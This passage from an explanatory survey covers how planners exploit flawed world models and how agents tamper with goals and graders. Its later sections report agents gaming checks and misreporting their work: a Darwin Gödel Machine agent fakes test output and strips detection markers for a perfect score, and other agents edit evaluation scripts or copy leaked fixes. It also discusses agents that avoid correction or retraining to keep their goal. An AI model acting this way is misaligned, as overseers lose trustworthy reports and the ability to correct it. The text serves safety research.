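Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the agents with nearly perfect dream scores had learned nothing useful. The agent in the top row scored well mainly because the model was broken, rather than because it had found a clever trick. At that temperature, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Higher temperatures made tricks that relied on one exact prediction less reliable, but too much randomness made the dream too hard to learn from. Finding the best temperature required testing agents in the real game.

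Here the search took place during training and produced a policy instead of a single plan. Robotics researchers now face the same problem with much larger models. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that robot policies trained in generative world models may exploit the model's biases, and it softens the reward for stretches of action where the model hallucinates heavily. *WoVR* (2026) periodically updates its video world model to keep up with the changing policy.

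### When two policies swap places

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, gives a formal definition. Let $T$ be the true dynamics of the environment and $T'$ the learned ones. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under $T$, meaning its expected total reward with later rewards discounted. The two sets of dynamics are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

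$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$

In words, $\pi$ is better than $\pi'$ in reality but worse in the model. Exploitability depends only on how the model orders policies, so a model that overestimates every policy by the same large amount is unexploitable. A model that is nearly right about every policy can still be exploitable if it puts two of them in the wrong order.

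Suppose the warehouse arm earns a reward of 1 for every step it holds a box, and nothing after dropping it. It can grip the box from the side or from the top. In reality, the side grip never slips, and the top grip slips with probability 0.05 at each step. The learned model swaps the two slip probabilities.

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, holding the box forever is worth $h = 1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. We call $h$ the *effective horizon*, which is roughly the number of future steps that count. A grip that slips with probability $\delta$ at each step is worth $h/(1+(h-1)\delta)$. For $\delta = 0.05$, this is $10/1.45$, or about 6.9.

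| | True value | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Side grip | 10 | 6.9 |
| Top grip | 6.9 | 10 |

The planner chooses the top grip and loses 3.1 of a possible 10, although none of the model's one-step probabilities is wrong by more than five percentage points. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the effective horizon is 100 and the top grip is worth only 16.8, so the same error makes the planner lose 83 of a possible 100.

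### Can a good enough model avoid it?

The paper's main theorem is that, on any policy set that contains an open subset, every pair of true and learned dynamics is exploitable unless one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all the policies identically. A set contains an open subset if, for some policy in it, every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set.

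The proof compares how the true value and the learned value change as the policy changes. At each policy, each value has a direction in which it increases fastest. If these directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other, which produces a reversed pair. If the directions agree everywhere, the two values must rank all policies alike.

Discarding bad policies doesn't help. The theorem also covers the set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of all nearly deterministic ones.

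The result is still less alarming than the paper's title suggests, because it proves only that a reversed pair exists somewhere. The pair may consist of two mediocre policies that the planner would never choose, or of two policies that differ by a trivial amount. The theorem also assumes finite numbers of states and actions, whereas a robot arm's positions and movements are continuous.

For this reason, the paper also considers a relaxed version in which a reversal counts only if both value gaps exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's one-step probabilities, measured by total variation distance. (In the grip example, $\delta$ is 0.05.) No reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ can occur as long as the effective horizon is at most

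$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \dfrac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$

With a tolerance of 1 and an error of 0.05, the safe horizon is about 5.5 steps. The grip example has a horizon of 10, so the bound doesn't cover it. Cutting the error to 0.01 extends the safe horizon to 11 steps, and a horizon of 100 needs an error of about 0.0001. A simpler rule is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, so planning twice as far requires a model about four times as accurate.

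This formula is hard to apply to a real robot because $\delta$ is the worst error over every state and action, including those missing from the recordings. No tighter bound of this form is possible, since the grip example (a two-state problem in the paper, without the box) reaches it exactly. But for a particular model, the bound can be far above the largest reversal. The researchers searched random dynamics for exploitable pairs and report two, both with an effective horizon of 10. In one, $\delta$ was 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. The model in the other pair was more accurate, with a $\delta$ of 0.64, but also more exploitable, with a largest reversal of 4.35.

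### Is this just reward hacking?

Reward hacking has almost the same definition, with two reward functions in place of two sets of dynamics: the true reward prefers $\pi$, and the stated reward prefers $\pi'$. The paper proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. Take the reversed pair and count how often each policy takes each action in each state under the true dynamics, with later visits discounted. Call these counts $F^{\pi}$ and $F^{\pi'}$, and define a new reward

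$R' = F^{\pi'} - F^{\pi}$

This reward favors what $\pi'$ does more often than $\pi$ does. An agent that had a perfect world model but optimized $R'$ would also prefer $\pi'$, so its choice between the two policies would look the same to an observer.

A mistake in the world model can't always reproduce the effect of a mistake in the reward. Suppose designers mean to reward an agent for pressing a green button but accidentally reward it for pressing a red one. The reward depends only on which button the agent presses, not on what happens afterwards, so no mistake about the world's dynamics could make a correctly rewarded agent prefer red.

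The two failures need different repairs. More recordings can correct a model that has the grips the wrong way round, because every slip shows what the model should have predicted, but they can't show that the designers meant green. Model exploitation is therefore easier to fix in principle, though a planner is exposed to both failures. The kind of self-improving coding agent described earlier avoids model exploitation by running each new version on a real test, but it can exploit the grader instead.

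### More search, worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often this happens when the cross-entropy method, the planner in the warehouse example, searches three published world models. The title compares a bad plan to an image optimized to fool a classifier. The paper opens with a mosaic of coloured blocks that a standard image classifier labels a tabby cat with probability 0.99.

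Tian and colleagues' most striking results come from Wall, a simulated task in which an agent must go through a door to reach a position on the other side of a wall. The world model was DINO-WM, which adds a trained predictor to a frozen image encoder. The planner sampled 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. Normally a system would carry out only the plan from the last round. For each of 148 problems, they carried out the plan from every round, always from the same starting position.

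The success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost fell the whole time. By round 30, the planner was failing on 52% of the problems it had solved in some earlier round. In all 61 cases the researchers could compare, the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the working plan it replaced.

Tian and colleagues also checked how well differences in predicted cost matched reality. When they carried out both candidates in a pair, the actual difference was on average 85% of the predicted difference at round 10 and 44% at round 20. In early rounds, some candidates are much better than others, so the ranking is informative. Later, the planner is choosing among similar candidates, and most of the predicted difference between them is model error.

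The low success rate on Wall came from a mismatch in the published training data, where the agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated how far an action would move the agent's position, and the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. Fine-tuning on corrected positions raised success to 0.82. The worst results therefore reflect a flaw in one dataset as much as a problem with planning in general. However, the model's error on held-out recordings had looked normal, so a developer who relied on that measure would have missed the problem.

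The researchers ran the same test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. LeWorldModel is the small JEPA used in the warehouse example, and JEPA-WM is a related model. Some runs used a planner called MPPI, which averages candidate action sequences, giving more weight to those that score better.

| World model and task | Planner | Solved in some round | Lost by the last round | Success alone | Success with check |
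|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 137 | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 110 | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | MPPI | 151 | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 104 | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
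| LeWorldModel, PushT | Cross-entropy | 178 | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 165 | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 48 | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 46 | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 50 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost 8% or less. Pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) was fairly safe with all three models. Cube, the task closest to the warehouse arm's, was in between, with success falling only from a peak of 0.68 to 0.64.

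### Catching the bad plans

A system could check its plans for signs of failure before carrying them out, but the scores that Tian and colleagues tested were at best modestly better than chance. On problems that the planner had solved at some point, they tried to separate later plans that failed from later plans that still worked. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one, so 0.5 is chance. Predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did slightly worse than chance. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

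This makes sense because the planner keeps only plans whose predicted ending looks like the goal. A person approving plans before the arm moves would need more information than the model's own scores.

Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52, but success on Cube fell slightly, to 0.61. Only 3% of the planned actions on Cube were out of range before the limit was applied, so most of the bad plans combined ordinary movements in a way that the model mispredicted.

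Tian and colleagues' own remedy, the *round-trip check*, compares a plan with its predicted consequences. They train a small network on real recordings to estimate the sum of the five small movements made between two consecutive latent states. It estimates only the sum because many different sequences of movements lead to the same place. During planning, the network estimates this sum from the predicted states for each block of five movements. If the plan contains a large movement but the predicted states imply a small one, the planner adds the mismatch to the plan's cost.

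The check raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.76 and on Cube from 0.64 to 0.79, while adding at most 3.1% to planning time. It raised success in all seven combinations with heavy losses, and five of those gains were statistically significant. Reacher gained little, probably because the joint torques of its simulated arm don't simply add up. The check produced no significant gain in the six safer combinations and seems to have hurt some of them. For example, JEPA-WM's success on PushT fell from 0.67 to 0.52.

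The researchers therefore suggest measuring the loss rate first, on about 50 problems, and adding the check only where the rate is high. Measuring it is easy in a simulator, but in a warehouse it would mean deliberately carrying out dozens of plans that might end with a dropped box.

The mismatch is also a term the planner minimises, so a long enough search might find plans that exploit errors in both the model and the check. Results on Wall hint at this, since success with the check dropped from 0.76 after 30 rounds to 0.65 after 60. Cube showed no such drop.

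### Why an accurate model can still choose badly

Developers usually train a world model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, then use it to choose actions. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the gap between these two aims *objective mismatch*. In its experiments, models with better one-step predictions did not always produce better control.

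*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or may never encounter the errors of a poor model. The paper proposes training the model and the policy on a shared objective, a lower bound on the real return, so that improving either one raises the bound.

Tian and colleagues found a small example on TwoRoom, another navigation task. Recomputing some of LeWorldModel's internal statistics cut its error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012, but the planner's loss rate rose from 7% to 10% and its success rate barely changed.

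Accuracy still matters, because correcting the Wall data fixed most of the problem there and a perfect model would leave the planner no errors to exploit. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the relationship between model accuracy and performance highly nuanced and cites work in which extra accuracy brought smaller and smaller gains.

The survey by Wang and colleagues traces the route from a prediction error to an injury as a chain:

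$r \to \Delta z_t \to \Delta p \to \Delta \hat{J}_c \to \Delta\,\text{rank}(\alpha) \to \Delta a_t \to \text{harm} \to \Delta D_{t+1}$

In the warehouse, the source $r$ might be a gripper that blocks the camera's view of a worker's hand. The latent state $z_t$ then leaves out the hand, and the predictor $p$ forecasts a clear path across the shelf. The estimated safety cost $\hat{J}_c$ of reaching straight across is too low, so that plan, $\alpha$, ranks first. The arm carries out the action $a_t$ and hits the hand. The recording enters the training data $D_{t+1}$, where a wrong label could lead to the same mistake again.

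The error causes harm only if every step in this chain happens. If the planner was going to send the arm the long way round anyway, the missing hand doesn't change the plan. Wang and colleagues call an error *decision-critical* if it changes a safety-relevant comparison, such as which plans are feasible or which is safest. Blurring the background might add a lot to the average prediction error without being decision-critical, but omitting a hand that takes up 1% of the image could be decision-critical.

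Search makes it especially risky to rank plans by their predicted cost. A model's predictions, and its confidence in them, can be right on average over recorded situations but wrong for the plans the planner selects. The survey therefore separates evidence about predictions, plans, behaviour and long-term operation, and argues that good results at one level don't establish good results at the next. For example, the arm may choose unsafe plans even if its model has a low prediction error, and the model may miss some hazards even if the arm has run for a month without collisions.

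### Penalties for uncertainty

The standard defence is to make the planner avoid predictions that the model has little basis for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form:

$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$

Here $u$ measures the model's uncertainty about taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Developers usually estimate $u$ with an *ensemble*. They train several predictors with different random starting weights and data order, then measure how much the predictions differ. The predictions tend to be similar where there is plenty of data and to differ where there is little. MOPO, a method from 2020, subtracts such a penalty from the reward. MOReL, from the same year, ends an imagined rollout in a penalty state once it leaves the region the data covers well.

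When Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among five predictors on Wall, success rose from 0.39 to 0.61, still below the 0.76 reached with the round-trip check. But disagreement can only reveal errors that the predictors don't share.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested ensembles on the kind of latent model that Dreamer uses, in four simulated control tasks with 50-step rollouts. When a rollout leaves familiar territory, models that work directly on joint positions and speeds tend to become visibly erratic, and disagreement within the ensemble rises. The latent models' errors were harder to detect because their rollouts drifted back towards familiar states, even though the same actions took the simulated body somewhere else. Disagreement started high and quickly fell to normal levels while the true error kept growing. The predicted rewards were also systematically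 too high, perhaps because the familiar states were mostly ones in which a trained agent was doing well.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a different weakness in DINO-WM on the block-pushing task. They trained three predictors and compared their disagreement with the real error in the block's position. Disagreement was a useful guide to the error one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56, but the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15 of an imagined rollout.

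They then made the floor slippery partway through a run, so the block kept sliding after a push. The position error grew to 2.79 times normal, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times normal. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which has no effect on the physics, increased disagreement more than any physical change did.

The predictors see three frames, which is enough to show that a block is sliding. Khan and Šiljak replaced the two older frames with copies of the newest one, which removes all evidence of motion, and the error hardly changed. So the predictors weren't using that evidence, probably because all of their training data came from a world with a single friction setting. Extra predictors trained in the same way would share the blind spot. The experiment covers one task, and the three predictors had only about 5%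 of the original model's training steps, but the original model ignored the motion as well. (The drift that Berger and colleagues describe didn't appear here, so it may be specific to Dreamer-type models.)

An uncertainty penalty can also make a system too cautious. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. The training data covers only one of them, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty never tries the other machine, even if it pays out far more often. The paper's alternative trains an agent across many models that all fit the data, so that it learns to try unfamiliar options and adapt. Across 33 datasets, this method roughly matched the leading cautious methods and set new records on seven. It aims for good average results, so it is less suited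 to settings where a single failure could injure someone, such as a robot arm working next to people.

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also raises some doubt about what the penalties fix. It replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, leaving no model errors to exploit. Methods that rely on these penalties then failed in most environments, when they should have performed better than before. The explanation involves the length of their rollouts.

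### Short horizons and replanning

The safe-horizon theorem seems to recommend looking only a few steps ahead. But its horizon is the effective one, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which measures how much the future counts. Many systems keep $\gamma$ high and shorten the imagined rollout instead, with a learned value function to estimate everything after the last step:

$\displaystyle\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j\,\hat{r}_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H Q$

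In this formula, $H$ is the number of imagined steps, the $\hat{r}$ terms are predicted rewards, and $Q$ is the value function's estimate. A shorter rollout relies less on the world model and more on $Q$, which can be too optimistic even without model errors. Short rollouts may end in states whose estimated values the system uses but never corrects, and this caused the failure when *Edge-of-Reach* used the true dynamics. Ni and colleagues found that rollouts of 64 to 512 steps, cut off when the ensemble's predictions disagreed too much, reduced this overestimation, while short rollouts failed badly without a penalty.

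A system could also reduce $\gamma$, or drop the value function and consider only the next few steps. The theorem's protection then applies, but the planner has no reason to avoid anything that happens after those steps. A robot arm that plans two seconds ahead won't avoid stacking boxes in a way that makes the shelf collapse in ten seconds.

Replanning avoids part of this problem, because each new camera frame limits how far errors in the imagined state can build up. In Tian and colleagues' tests, it raised success on Cube from 0.64 to 0.70, and to 0.81 with the round-trip check. On Wall, success reached 0.88 within two plans, but that test also stopped each search after ten rounds, before the plans began to deteriorate.

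A new frame corrects the system's estimate of where things are, but not its model of how they behave. If the arm's model predicts that the secure grip will slip and the slipping grip will hold, every new plan will choose the grip that slips. Comparing each prediction with the next real frame can at least show that something is wrong. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, the mismatch between predictions and real frames roughly doubled while the ensemble's disagreement fell. The system can make this comparison only after the arm has moved, which leaves time to correct a sliding block but is too late to prevent a drop.

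## Would either system tamper with its own goal or its grader?

A planner that exploits an error in its world model is still pursuing the goal its designers gave it, even if badly. *Tampering* means changing the goal, the grader or the grader's inputs instead of doing the task. Researchers sometimes call this wireheading, a reference to 1950s experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate their brain's pleasure centre through an electrode, and forgot to eat and sleep.

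In theory, a system that predicts the consequences of its actions can have good reason not to change its goal. Self-improving coding agents have already tampered with their graders in experiments.

### Three agents and a chess game

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, typing a certain command instead of a move replaces the agent's goal with one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1.

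Suppose the agent expects to win six of its next ten games if it keeps its goal. If it changes the goal, its future self will be equally satisfied with any move and will lose all ten. Whether it types the command to change the goal depends on how it scores those games.

| Agent | Goal used to score future games | Who it expects to choose the moves | Score for keeping the goal | Score for changing it |
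|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present self | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its changed self | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, because its future self will rate even a lost game as perfect. The ignorant agent is indifferent to typing it. It judges outcomes by its present goal, but it predicts the future as if its present self would keep choosing the moves, so it doesn't foresee the losses. Only the realistic agent has a reason to preserve its goal, because it foresees the losses and judges them by its present goal.

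Let $u_t$ be the agent's goal at time $t$, written as a function that scores histories. The hedonistic agent maximises the expected value of $\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_{k+1}$, scoring each future step by the goal it will have by then. The other two agents maximise the expected value of $\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_t$, scoring every future step by their current goal, and differ only in how they predict future actions.

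The paper proves a general version of each result. For a hedonistic agent, always choosing the goal that scores everything as 1 is an optimal policy. In the worst case, such an agent cares only about surviving to keep receiving that score, and might be hard to switch off. An ignorant agent calculates the same value whether or not it changes itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will switch only to policies that perform equally well by its original goal. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code.

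That last result is close to true by definition, as the paper nearly concedes, because the realistic agent is defined as the one that correctly predicts how well its original goal will fare. The result also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do and optimizes perfectly. In the worst case, a slightly imperfect agent can lose value exponentially over time by modifying itself. Discounting helps explain this. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a loss of 10 points 22 steps ahead counts for about 1 point today, so an agent that tolerates errors of 1 point may accept a successor that will lose 10.

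### Scoring the future with the present reward

A reinforcement learning agent gets its reward from a program, and a capable agent might find a way to alter that program. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards the agent for rocks. If the agent visits a user on the grid, the user corrects the mistake. The grid also has one switch for rocks and one for diamonds. When the agent steps on a switch, the reward for that object flips between −1 and +1.

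A standard agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, so it sets both switches to +1 and collects everything. The paper's remedy is for the agent to score predicted futures with the reward function it has now. Schmidhuber had proposed this for his Gödel machine, which could rewrite its reward function along with the rest of its code. If $S_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ stands for the reward function's settings at that time, an agent planning at time $k$ maximises

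$\displaystyle\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$

Flipping a switch changes $\Theta_t$ for later times but not $\Theta_k$, so the agent gains nothing by it.

This remedy needs a model that predicts consequences. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the agent has to simulate the states that would follow from different policies and score them with its present reward function. Many reinforcement learning agents are "model-free", which *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes as learning only how much reward to expect from each action. If such an agent steps on a switch and then receives more reward, it learns to expect more reward from stepping on switches. It has no predicted states to score with the earlier reward function.

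The warehouse arm already plans in the recommended way. Its planner scores all 3,000 imagined futures against its current goal photograph, so a future in which somebody swaps the photograph for an easier one doesn't score higher for the swap. LeCun's design goes further by making the intrinsic cost unchangeable. World models therefore have an advantage here, as long as the planner scores predicted states with a cost function it already has.

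The theorem also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

### Correction, feedback and false inputs

An agent that acts to preserve its goal will do so even if the goal is mistaken. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent that anticipates how its future self will behave avoids the user, whose correction would make its future self stop pushing rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe an agent that plans as if it will always have its present goal. It leaves the switches alone but doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects its goal and it ends up collecting diamonds.

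It is essentially the ignorant agent from the 2016 paper, which treated an agent's failure to anticipate its own changes as a hazard. Here that failure lets people correct the agent, but it also means the agent won't protect its goal from accidents. The warehouse arm has the same limitation because its 25-step plan takes no account of later plans with other photographs, so its operator can change the goal without resistance.

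If people train the reward function with their feedback, an agent can also gain by influencing those people. One proposed solution is to make the agent treat feedback as evidence about a fixed but unknown goal, so that misleading evidence doesn't help it. Another is to have the agent work out what reward function people would have given it if it had followed a safe default policy, and maximise that. Both designs still give the agent a reason to seek information, and the paper warns that an agent could forcefully interrogate its user. Either design could also ignore a valid correction. For example, the first could dismiss good feedback if its designers were wrong about how feedback relates to what people want.

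Scoring the future with the present reward function also doesn't help if the agent can give that function false information. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that it has arrived, and stops driving. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers four types of agent with access to a "delusion box" that lets them control their own inputs. The box undermines three of them, including reinforcement learners, and only the agent that seeks knowledge still behaves as expected.

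The warehouse arm could do something similar by holding a photo of the full shelf in front of its camera. The encoder would produce a latent state close to the goal, and the cost function would return a very low value. The arm is unlikely to find this trick, because its world model was trained on no examples of anyone covering the lens and so has little basis for predicting the result. But a more general model might predict it correctly, and better predictions would then make the system less safe.

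Bill Hibbard proposed a fix, which the 2019 paper develops: base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what the camera currently shows. An agent that remembers covering the lens should still believe that the boxes are on the conveyor. For this to work, the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, which is the pointing problem again. Retraining can change how the model represents its beliefs, so an agent that anticipates this may have a reason to resist retraining.

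### The missing markers

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a real example of false inputs. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the context became very long, the underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one log, it invented output showing six passing tests for Django, a web framework, in a total of 0.001 seconds, and then explained why such a short time was to be expected.

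Sakana AI, which took part in the project, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the fake logs entered the agent's context, so it later acted as if its changes had passed their tests. The agent also misled itself, so this looks more like confabulation than deceit.

The researchers then ran the system for 150 rounds with the new objective of stopping the faking. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could score up to 2 points on each. It earned the first point if its log showed no fake tool use. An agent that earned this point got the second if every call to the language model used a tool. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

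To detect faked tool calls, the researchers added special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If a marker turned up in the model's own plain text, the model had imitated a tool call. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking code from any agent that was editing itself.

One agent reached a score of 1.67 without cheating. Agents in its lineage had improved the logging of tool calls, then tried various fixes, such as deleting a made-up result from the text when the tool hadn't run.

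Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 without solving the problem, after only two modifications in its lineage. It had replaced the marked log entries with a new format, which a code comment described as a "structured format instead of text markers", so the detector had nothing to find.

The edit left the detector's code intact but tampered with its inputs. It looks like routine tidying and may have raised the score by accident. The system selects changes that produce high scores, so it would favor this one even if the edit wasn't meant to raise the score.

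Sakana AI reports that the markers disappeared "in some cases". The archive records every agent's parent and every change, so reviewers caught the problem by tracing the lineage of a suspicious score and reading the edits. Zhang and colleagues saw more of this behaviour when agents could read the checking code, so hiding it had helped. But that wasn't enough, because the log still passed through code that the agents controlled.

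### How common is it?

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, searched the published records of five systems for similar edits. The three systems not discussed earlier are ADAS and AFlow, which search for better agent designs and workflows, and ScientistOne, an automated research system whose agents edit their workspaces. A language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, audited the changes one iteration at a time.

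| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings carried by the final best agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not traceable |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some of the findings entered the lineage in the first ten iterations, and selection had not removed them by the end, after 80 to 100 iterations.

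The audit defines tampering broadly, ignoring intent and whether the edit raised the score, so these numbers don't mean that the Darwin Gödel Machine cheated in 63% of its iterations. The definition covers an edit that overwrites the recorded accuracy with 1.0, but also one that leaves records incomplete or credits a result to the wrong version. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues reviewed their own main experiments and found no harmful or malicious behaviour.

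The auditor also makes mistakes. In a test with planted edits, it found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. At that false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag an iteration of ten harmless edits 48% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. The real rate may be lower, because the harmless edits in the test were designed to resemble tampering. The persistence of early findings is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

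*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu, 2026) used a narrower definition and a more direct measurement. Language-model agents worked on machine learning tasks in a workspace that logged every file change, and the benchmark compared each agent's reported result with a trusted one. In about half of the ordinary runs, agents tried to change how their score was computed or reported. Locking the evaluator stopped this completely but increased median running time by 25–31%. It didn't stop agents from reading held-out data, which needed a separate defence.

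Removing such protection can make a score meaningless. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a system that evolves the scaffold around a model. In one run, the researchers deliberately removed the system's container and did not restore protected files. The agent immediately targeted the evaluation script, and the run then reported 100% on every measure. In this setup, the search behaves like the hedonistic agent, because it judges the new version with a grader that the new version has changed.

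### Fooling a simulator and fooling a grader

Suppose the warehouse arm's world model wrongly predicts that a box will balance on the edge of the shelf. The planner chooses to place it there, the arm carries out the plan, and the box falls. The next camera frame shows the failure, and the recording can help correct the model. Model exploitation and reward hacking have almost the same formal definition, but here the system gets no actual reward from the exploit.

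By contrast, a successful trick on a grader is rewarded. When the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent removed the markers, it received a perfect score. The score is the search's only measure of success, so the agent's descendants can inherit the trick.

Training a language model's weights can have the same effect. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on software repair, describes agents that looked up the published fix for a bug instead of working it out from the bug report. Their patches passed the tests, and the developers warn that training can reinforce this behaviour, raising scores without improving performance at the task. They now prepare environments to deal with leaked solutions and audit for these shortcuts throughout training.

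This makes tampering a more persistent problem for coding agents than model exploitation is for planners. But a planner has to make mistakes before it can correct its model, which is acceptable when it drops a box but not when it crushes someone's hand. It may also record a failure as a success if the failure happens out of the camera's view. A coding agent's bad edit in a sandbox is much easier to undo than an injury, because the archive still contains the previous version.

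The contrast also fails for world models that predict rewards, as MuZero's and Dreamer's do. If the warehouse replaced the goal photograph with a pressure sensor that gave a reward whenever something rested on the shelf, the arm could earn the reward by pressing down with its gripper. A model that had learned this would predict a high reward, the planner would choose to press, and the reward would arrive as predicted. The planner would be maximising the reward it expected to receive, like the standard agent that flips the switches, so having a world model wouldn't prevent this.

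Hidden tests give a coding agent something closer to a check against reality. An agent that optimizes only a visible score tends to find more ways to game it the longer it searches. In an earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026), the rate at which agents improved a visible score without improving at the real task rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimization to 57.8% after 100. Tian and colleagues saw a similar pattern in planners, whose plans on Wall got worse with more search.

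*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that tests rewrites of an AI agent. The agent sees a public score while it works on a task, but the system keeps a rewrite only if the agent's average score on private data improves. Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

The researchers then tested the agents on a different task, writing faster versions of small programs for graphics processors. Each agent could see how fast its program ran in isolation. The researchers put the program into a real training run and counted the attempt as reward hacking if the speedup didn't carry over. The reward hacking rate was 55% for the original agent and 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for an agent that engineers had developed over two years. The test had only 38 cases, so the gap between the final agent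 and the human-built one is about three cases. Still, selection on a hidden score didn't make the agents more prone to reward hacking, and may have made them less so.

One of the accepted agents also repaired a grader. A private scoring script crashed on every test case if any single case failed, and the agent added a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the agent repaired the broken evaluation rather than exploiting it. But the repair means that the agent's code could affect how the private script ran, so a different patch might have inflated the score.

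A hidden test is therefore only useful if the agent can't control what reaches it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's checking code was hidden, but its markers weren't protected. This problem is harder for systems that improve their own graders. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* lets its evaluators evolve, but before using a new evaluator, it checks it against a ground truth that doesn't depend on the evaluators. Someone still has to supply that ground truth and keep it out of the agents' reach.

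## Could either system develop an inner optimizer with a different goal?

Most of the failures described so far start from an identifiable goal, such as a photograph of a full shelf or a benchmark score. Training might also produce a network that runs its own search towards a goal nobody specified. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named this possibility *mesa-optimization* in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

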